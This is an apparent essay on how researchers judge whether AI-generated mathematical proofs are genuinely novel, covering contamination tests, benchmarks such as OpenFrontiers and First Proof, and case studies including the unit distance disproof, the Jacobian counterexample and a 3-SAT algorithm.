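A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step in the proof of a theorem, written in a formal language, follows from the axioms and previously checked results. It does not check when the proof was written or where it came from. The formula for problem 397 is correct whether a model derived it or remembered it from a Chinese test.

A proof checker's library can't serve as a record of known results, because mathematicians have formalised only a tiny part of the research literature. A checker also can't establish that the formal theorem means what Erdős meant, so it can accept a proof that answers a misread question.

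One approach is to give models problems that are very probably unsolved and check their proofs by machine. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 Erdős problems that were interesting and appeared difficult. Most have received a great deal of attention, so they are less likely to have a forgotten solution than the obscure problems on Bloom's site. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other models scored zero.

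If the problem really was open, a success on this benchmark can't come from copying a complete published solution. But Adamczewski and Bloom caution that the solution may not contain a significant new idea, because even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. Experts may need a long time to decide how much of a proof is new, even though the checker can confirm at once that it is correct.

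### Five tests and their errors

Researchers have several ways to test for novelty, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Test | An old solution can pass as new if | A new solution can look old if |
|---|---|---|
| Experts search the literature | The earlier proof is obscure, unpublished or in different terms | The earlier work reached the same answer by another method |
| A program compares the answer with the training text | The model reworded its source | The match is only the question or a stock phrase |
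| The problem appeared after the training cutoff | Its solution, or a close relative, is older | The cutoff rule excludes an older problem whose solution the model never saw |
| The problem's author kept the solution unpublished | Someone else had already published one | A partial leak rules out the problem but gave the model no real help |
| A benchmark asks for solutions found after the cutoff | The model's developer already had the solution | The benchmark discards a problem that the model solved unaided |

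Of these methods, only expert search directly tests whether a solution is new to the world. A search can disprove novelty by finding a single earlier paper, but it can never prove it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of 50 open problems reportedly solved with AI, therefore treats its list as a record of claims rather than a count of problems solved. Experts can also mistake a new proof for an old one if they find the answer in the literature but overlook a difference in the proof. The literature already contained a solution to problem 281, for example, but the AI system's solution was different.

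A narrower question is whether the solution is new to the system, which one can test by comparing the answer with the training text. In 2025, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the OLMo models' public training text for passages that match a model's output word for word. Such a tool would find no match for a proof copied from the training text with every symbol changed, even though the idea would be the same.

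### Reused ideas in research proposals

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi measured this problem outside mathematics. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel AI-written research ideas seemed, and in one, they rated these ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 AI-written research documents.

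The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the source papers' authors. Only a small fraction of the documents seemed completely original. None of the copied documents credited its source, and automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching reused ideas.

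With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, and it may differ for newer models. The change in instructions matters more than the exact figure. Experts search the literature when asked to find a proposal's source, but when asked to rate its novelty they compare it with what comes to mind, so high ratings may partly reflect how little of the literature any one reader remembers.

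### Recent and unpublished problems

A simple way to prevent copying is to choose a result too recent to be in the training text. In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tried this with a paper on gradient descent. Its first version proved that a certain property holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L bounds how quickly the slope can change. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the result.

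After about 18 minutes, the model had a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L. It had not searched the web, and its proof differed from the one in the second version. A model that had copied the second version would probably have reached 1.75/L, so stopping at 1.5/L is good evidence that the model did its own work. Bubeck describes the proof as a more standard variant of the one in the first version, so it was still close to the model's starting point.

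First Proof, a project by 11 mathematicians, uses problems from their own research whose solutions they had not published. They released ten problems in February 2026 and the answers about a week later. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?* that this design guarantees that solving the problems takes novel reasoning.

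The results of the first round contradict that. In the organisers' own tests, AI systems correctly proved only the ninth and tenth problems, and a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). An archived copy of organiser Martin Hairer's website also contained a sketch of the proof for the first problem. The models still failed that problem, so a model can't necessarily use a proof sketch that has leaked.

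Even a correct answer to an unpublished problem may require little originality. Meng and colleagues fully checked only one of their ten answers. It refuted an inequality about polynomials with the case of degree 1, where the inequality fails as they had written it. This trivial special case is much like the misread questions in the DeepMind study.

Companies with stronger systems did better in the first round. Expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's ten solutions correct, though people had given its models feedback along the way. A majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that received a passing grade. Thirty referees reviewed 39 solutions without knowing who had written them, and assessed novelty and citations as well as correctness. This process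 is closer to how a journal reviews a paper, but it depends on the referees' opinions, and people have to repeat the work for every new system.

### Repeating discoveries that others have made

A rediscovery benchmark tests whether a model can reach a recent result without access to it. The result is already known, but it may be new to the system. For *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 mathematical problems that people or AI systems solved in 2026 and 90 that remain open. They tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones. Each model had three hours per problem and was required to write its proof in Lean.

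Without access to outside sources, the models solved between 0 and 7 of the 40 problems with known solutions. Letting them read material published before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions was public, made no consistent difference. With the live web, they solved between 1 and 27. In 167 of the 181 successes with the live web, the model had opened a page that contained or linked to a known solution. The models failed all 28 attempts at problem 152 from Erdős's list without the live web, but succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts with it, each time after opening the problem's page or its forum thread.

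The date of a solution cannot rule out copying, because AI systems supplied the main mathematical idea for 55 of the 110 solved problems. If an OpenAI model solved a problem in August, a later OpenAI model may have trained on that work, even if its official cutoff is before August. Yao and colleagues therefore also report results that exclude problems the model's own developer had solved and problems whose solutions were public before the model's cutoff.

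GPT-6.1-sol, the best model without outside sources, solved 7 of the 40 problems. It solved 3 of the 25 that the strict rule excluded and 4 of the 15 that remained. Since it did no better on the excluded problems, there is little sign that it was recalling earlier OpenAI work. The rule may have discarded some real rediscoveries, though the numbers are small.

Low scores can also understate what a model can find. Some models gave up within minutes. When the researchers kept prompting Claude Sonnet 5.5 to continue, its score without outside sources rose from 0 to 4. A model may also have the right argument but fail to write it in Lean. Most of the successes without the live web came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions, so the results that models have rediscovered on this benchmark so far are mostly fairly simple.

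### When the training data are secret

The developers of the strongest models don't publish their training text, so nobody outside can search it for an earlier version of a solution. Inside access doesn't solve the problem either. In the study of 700 problems led by Google DeepMind, Feng and colleagues could read Aletheia's full logs, but they say they could not have detected a solution that had leaked into the model's training.

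Training data can also include material outside the published literature, such as drafts, private notes, conversations with users, and solutions that experts wrote for the developer. Liu reports that when OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. A literature search can't confirm or refute this, because it covers only published work.

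Ideas can also enter through the prompt. Adamczewski and Bloom note that companies often don't disclose how much mathematicians guided a model, or how many attempts failed. If a prompt suggested the decisive method, the idea came from a person, even if it was new to the system. Outsiders would need the full exchange to see this, because a polished proof doesn't include the prompts.

A developer could search its model's training data for sources of a solution and publish the results. Finding a match would be much more informative than finding none, since a search for similar wording can miss the same idea in another notation. Outsiders would also have to trust that the search covered all the model's training data, including outputs from the developer's earlier models.

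## Where did the ideas in the AI proofs of 2026 come from?

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed his conjectured answer until an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. The result is almost certainly new, because specialists knew the problem so well that a forgotten earlier disproof is very unlikely. It is harder to tell which ideas in the proof were new.

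*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of its nine authors. They could also draw on the model's chain of thought, which outsiders rarely see.

### Erdős's grid as a set of numbers

In a square grid with spacing 1, a typical point has four neighbours at distance 1. It has 12 at distance 5. Four of these lie along its row and column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts all 12 at distance 1. A typical point in the original grid has 32 neighbours at distance √1,105.

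The number 1,105 works well because it is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Number theorists write the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. The prime 5 then splits into two mirror-image factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from 0. The primes 13 and 17 split in the same way, and each new prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours.

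Larger distances need a larger grid, because too many neighbours fall outside a small one. With the best choice of distance, Erdős's grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, for some constant c, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances for a fixed ε above zero.

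### Fields of growing degree

A number field contains the fractions and some added roots, and adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing its numbers always gives another number in the field. Erdős's grid belongs to the field made from the fractions and i. This field has degree 2, because specifying a number a + bi takes two fractions, a and b. Adding √2 as well gives a field of degree 4.

The new construction uses fields of ever higher degree. In the simplified version, it works as follows.

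1. Take a suitable field of degree 2f that contains i. Each of its numbers has f versions, apart from mirror images. Replacing √2 with −√2, for example, turns one version into another.
2. Take a prime, such as 101, that splits in this field into f mirror-image pairs of factors. There are k + 1 ways to divide k factors between the two members of a pair, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations in all. Some of these don't correspond to actual numbers, but at least (k + 1)^f / r^(2f) different numbers of size 1 remain. Here r limits how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread out.
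3. Collect the numbers with a certain fixed denominator whose f versions all have a size of at most R. There are at most C^f of them, for some constant C.
4. Plot one version of each number as a point in the plane. Two points are one unit apart if their numbers differ by one of the numbers from step 2.

The number of points and the number of neighbours per point now both grow exponentially with f. If there were n = 1,000,000^f points with 10^f neighbours each, that would be n^(1/6) neighbours per point. The real figures are far less favourable, but a large enough k outweighs the losses, provided r stays below a fixed limit as the degree grows.

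Alon and colleagues calculate an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ for one explicit choice of fields. With that exponent, the extra factor reaches 2 only when the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, but that exponent is enough to disprove the conjecture. Mathematicians improved on the model's result within weeks.

### The known parts and the new step

Most of the ideas were already in the literature. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown that there are infinite towers of fields, each field containing the one before, in which r stays bounded. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had combined splitting primes with a counting argument like the one in step 2, for a different purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Coding theorists had used fields from such towers to design codes and pack spheres in high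 dimensions.

The new step was to let the degree grow in a problem about the plane. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this was hard to see because a mathematician generalising Erdős's grid would naturally pick one larger field and take more and more of its numbers. This gives the same bound Erdős had, whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that a higher degree would help. The benefit appears only when the size limit R stays fixed and the degree grows.

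Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He considered the key step, increasing the degree, but didn't pursue it because he thought it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

According to Arul Shankar, most of the chain of thought consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. One passage in the chain of thought says that the best arrangements might need numbers of enormous degree, and concludes that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

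The model seems to have made only partial use of the relevant papers. Its proof relied on a weaker form of the argument by Hajir and his co-authors, which made the calculation more delicate than necessary. Sawin later found that a single splitting prime is enough. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. She writes that readers would assume a human who left out this work had found the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model that has in some sense read everything.

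Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a person had to meet to find the counterexample:

1. spend a lot of time on the problem
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős often said he believed it
3. think it worthwhile to extend the original grid to other number fields
4. know enough about infinite towers of fields to see that existing theory could finish the proof.

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four, as the model did. Wood believes that the nine authors and people like them would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do that before the model's proof.

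### Measuring difficulty in hints

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, proposes a way to measure how much an expert was missing. The difficulty of a proof is roughly the length of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could rebuild it. Length is measured in bits, so k bits can distinguish 2^k different hints. An expert with no help could try them all, so Gowers suggests a cost of about

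2^k + t

where t is the time needed to rebuild the proof once the expert has the right hint.

Suppose an expert needs a million steps without a hint, 2,000 steps with a 10-bit hint and 10 steps with a 20-bit hint. Adding the number of possible hints of each length gives totals of about 1,000,001, 3,024 and 1,048,586. The 10-bit hint gives the proof's difficulty because its total is the lowest. The 20-bit hint leaves almost no work, but finding it by trial and error would take more than a million attempts.

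Gowers's first hint for the unit distance proof is to look for a counterexample. A choice between two options normally counts as one bit, but this hint is worth more because Gowers had worked on the problem a little and never thought of trying to disprove it. A hint carries more information when the expert finds it surprising. In information theory, for example, an outcome that someone gave a probability of 1 in 32 is worth five bits.

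The next hint is to generalise Erdős's grid, a standard move that should need few bits. Sawin suggested a third hint, using fields of increasing degree while keeping the splitting primes within a fixed size. He thought this would help a great deal but probably would not reduce the rest to an exercise.

Gowers concludes that the full list of hints is fairly short, since an expert could look up most of the other ideas. He speculates that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a closely related problem, the number of different distances among n points, would need many more hints because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. Nobody has yet written down the hints for either proof and counted the bits, and the count would depend on which experts receive them.

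### Stellar Colosseum's rerun

If the hints are short, a different system should be able to find the same route by trying many possible hints. Google researchers tested this with a system that organises many copies of a language model (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026, *Stellar Colosseum*).

The system looks for a strategy before it tries to write a proof.

1. Proposing: many copies of the model each write a strategy card, with one main route, at most two backups, and the first serious obstacle.
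2. Attacking: other copies look for counterexamples, hidden assumptions and misused theorems. Their objections stay attached to the card.
3. Merging: further copies each receive a few randomly chosen cards with their objections, and write one new card that repairs, combines or drops the old routes. This repeats until one card is left.
4. Deciding: another copy judges whether the route is definite enough to divide into sections. If it isn't, the system starts another round of exploration.

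In one configuration, the system merges 32 cards into 16, then 8, then 5, then 1. Each copy that merges cards receives up to five, so each of the first 32 cards goes to 2.5 copies on average. A promising but flawed idea therefore has several chances to be kept. Between rounds, the system keeps a record of proved lemmas, useful references and failed approaches, including exactly where each one failed.

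On a benchmark of 300 theorems from computer science conferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% when asked directly and 54.0% within this system, according to an automated grader. The system used much more computation, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from its design.

They then ran it on the unit distance problem with the same model and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft that used towers of number fields, the same central design as OpenAI's proof. Lin and colleagues describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound with a fixed ε, which is weaker than saying it proves one.

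The model could hardly have remembered the answer, because it was released before OpenAI announced its disproof on 20 May 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists the model's release date as 19 February 2026 and the end of its training knowledge as January 2025. But the older papers on towers and splitting primes came out early enough to be in the training data.

However, Lin and colleagues already knew the answer when they ran the test, and they don't quote the prompt they gave the system. The draft's title begins "A constructive lower bound", and if the prompt asked for such a bound, it revealed Gowers's first hint, because a counterexample to the conjecture is a constructive lower bound. They also report only this one run and don't say whether others failed. The rerun is good evidence that a second model can find the middle of the argument, but weaker evidence that this model would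 have chosen to disprove the conjecture.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The chain of thought is missing for the next famous result, which concerns the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that the map can then be reversed as a whole, so no two inputs give the same output.

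On 19 July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with raising the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Nobody had yet published the prompts or the model's output, according to *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, a Monash Lens article from the week of the announcement.

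Mathematicians could check the map almost immediately but could not tell where it came from. Mathew said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that it would be "nice to be able to tell a story."

Terence Tao worked out such a story in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He first explains why a blind search would almost certainly have failed. A map of this size consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables. Each has 120 coefficients, so a search can adjust only 360 in total. The map's Jacobian determinant is in general a polynomial of degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients have to be zero.

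Tao's reconstruction starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. This multiplication is three-to-one. For example, (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3) can arise in three ways, because any of its three factors could be the linear one. But if the linear factor is roughly known and shares no root with the quadratic, a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and it remains clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not as a whole, as a counterexample requires.

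This map still has too many dimensions, so Tao fixes the scale of the two factors and keeps only the cubics in a three-dimensional slice. For one type of slice, the allowed pairs of factors form ordinary three-dimensional space after a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The resulting map is the original one, apart from trivial changes of variables.

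Multiplying polynomials is familiar mathematics, so the new part is the discovery that this slice works. But Tao's route is a reconstruction by people who already had the answer, and Fable may have taken a different one. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, mentions a geometric explanation by David Speyer, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. With help from Fable, Gao extends the construction to every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open.

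The forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* gives an informal example of Gowers's hints. It recommends working in three dimensions rather than two, looking for a three-to-one map rather than a two-to-one one, and avoiding the standard reformulations of the problem. The writer, who is not a mathematician, found that such a short list was probably not enough for Fable to succeed consistently, so they wrote a longer prompt. These hints also rely on knowing the answer, but they suggest that the model needed little more than to be told where to look.

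### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In the 3-SAT problem, a solver has to set n on-off switches so that every rule on a list is satisfied. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. There are 2^n ways to set the switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. A method that never took more than 2^(√n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but 2^(n/100) steps would not be few enough to do so.

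In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. The algorithm also counts all the valid settings of the variables, which is harder than finding one. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (roughly ten million words) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

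The 92 references give some idea of what the algorithm builds on. They include work on networks of tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers), on counting problems with complex-number weights and on fast ways to detect a route that visits every point once. More surprisingly, several are about the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which (xy)z can differ from x(yz). The list doesn't show which of these works the idea came from, and some may have been added afterwards.

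At first, even experts struggled to work out where the main idea came from. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead efforts to understand and check its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*), so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. They still planned to write a proof that people could follow in full. Anthropic's paper carries the label "some parts" for human understanding on the preprint site that hosts it. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow (2026) in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

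Two models reaching the same result in the same month suggests that the strongest systems had become capable of finding it, rather than that one of them was extraordinarily lucky. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a smaller coincidence earlier in the year that shows how this can happen. Two teams heard the same question about encryption at a Berkeley institute, gave it to the same OpenAI model, and submitted their papers about three hours apart.

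One of those authors, Prabhanjan Ananth, remembered just before posting that he had seen the model's first scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent and her collaborators had published essentially the same scheme that year, but the proof that it was secure in the stronger sense was new. Readers could not have told from the model's answer alone that the scheme and the proof had different origins.

### Proofs in number theory and physics

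OpenAI's October results included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions that describe prime numbers. The company also proved a broader statement that rules them out, a weaker form of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that mathematicians were competing to simplify the first of these proofs. Ben Green of Oxford found a particularly elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and states that "no human originality is claimed." Kevin Barreto aimed for more elementary, classical tools, which shortened the proof to three pages.

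People can also disagree about where the ideas in a long proof came from. In October, OpenAI's model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who accepted it, said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. Wood had made the same complaint about the unit distance proof.

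### Searching through lists of problems

An AI company can also find problems that suit its models by giving a model a long list of them, checking the answers and keeping the successes. Daniel Litt contrasts this with human mathematicians, who choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply. He thinks the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from working through whole lists.

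| Run | Problems | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 700 | 4 new solutions, full or partial | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, reported May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, counting partial progress | about 9% |

The shares are not directly comparable. The first run is the study of Erdős problems in which specialists searched hard for earlier solutions. The second covered only Erdős problems already written in formal logic, as Quanta Magazine explains. For the third, the number of successes comes from Retraction Watch (2026), *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, and the number of attempts comes from Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *New Math from OpenAI*. Most of those attempts used a single prompt.

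DeepMind said its May run cost a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the run cost about $12,000 per solution, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

A low success rate can still produce many results if the list of problems is long enough. But the solved problems are not typical, because they are the ones a model can solve with ideas it already has. Wood points out that people who see only the successes don't see how often a model's claimed proofs were wrong.

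The way people present a problem also matters. Barreto and Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on an Erdős problem when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier. In Gowers's terms, such a prompt is a small hint that a solution is worth looking for, though it supplies no mathematical idea.

### Recombination or original ideas?

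In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argued that AI's mathematical results fall into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. Others apply existing techniques that experts didn't know or hadn't thought of using. Models had not built a substantial new theory in either group, and the essay concludes that "true novelty is still largely beyond their reach."

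Shankar drew a different conclusion from the unit distance proof, writing that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". The disagreement is partly about words, because the essay accepts that choosing the right direction and seeing an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, and Shankar does not claim that the model built a theory.

The unit distance proof fits the essay's description well. Its parts were known, and Bloom notes that it contains no powerful new geometric tools. But it gave mathematicians a procedure they could reuse. Bloom and three others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

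Sawin tried to extend that procedure to the number of different distances among n points and to unit distances in three dimensions, and met serious obstacles in both. Each well-chosen prime can multiply the count of unit distances in the plane by a fixed factor, but for the number of different distances, a prime of size N helps only by a factor of about 1 + 1/N, which is too little to offset the loss from including it.

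The Jacobian counterexample is harder to judge. The essay suggests that the model combined learned intuition with an extensive computer search. Tao's figures make some guidance very likely, but without seeing the model's working, outsiders can't tell whether it searched through many maps or reasoned from a structure like the one Tao describes.

The October results came after the essay and fit it less well. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a counterexample only in a broad sense, since the model had to invent an algorithm and prove that it always works. The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros confirmed what most number theorists expected, so it is not a counterexample.

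The Landau–Siegel proof is also harder to explain the way unit distances could be explained, by saying that nobody with the right knowledge had looked in the right direction. Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, told Quanta Magazine that he and others had spent decades trying to prove this result, so people with the right expertise had been working on the right statement. Barreto's three pages use mostly classical tools, which suggests that these experts had missed a new use of known techniques rather than a new theory.

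Tsimerman warns that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious". Once experts have read a human proof, they can usually break it into known parts too. Gowers's measure would be fairer if researchers wrote down the hints for several human and AI proofs and tested them on experts who had not seen the proofs. In May, Gowers expected that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Landau–Siegel proof, which came five months later, is a strong candidate for such a case.
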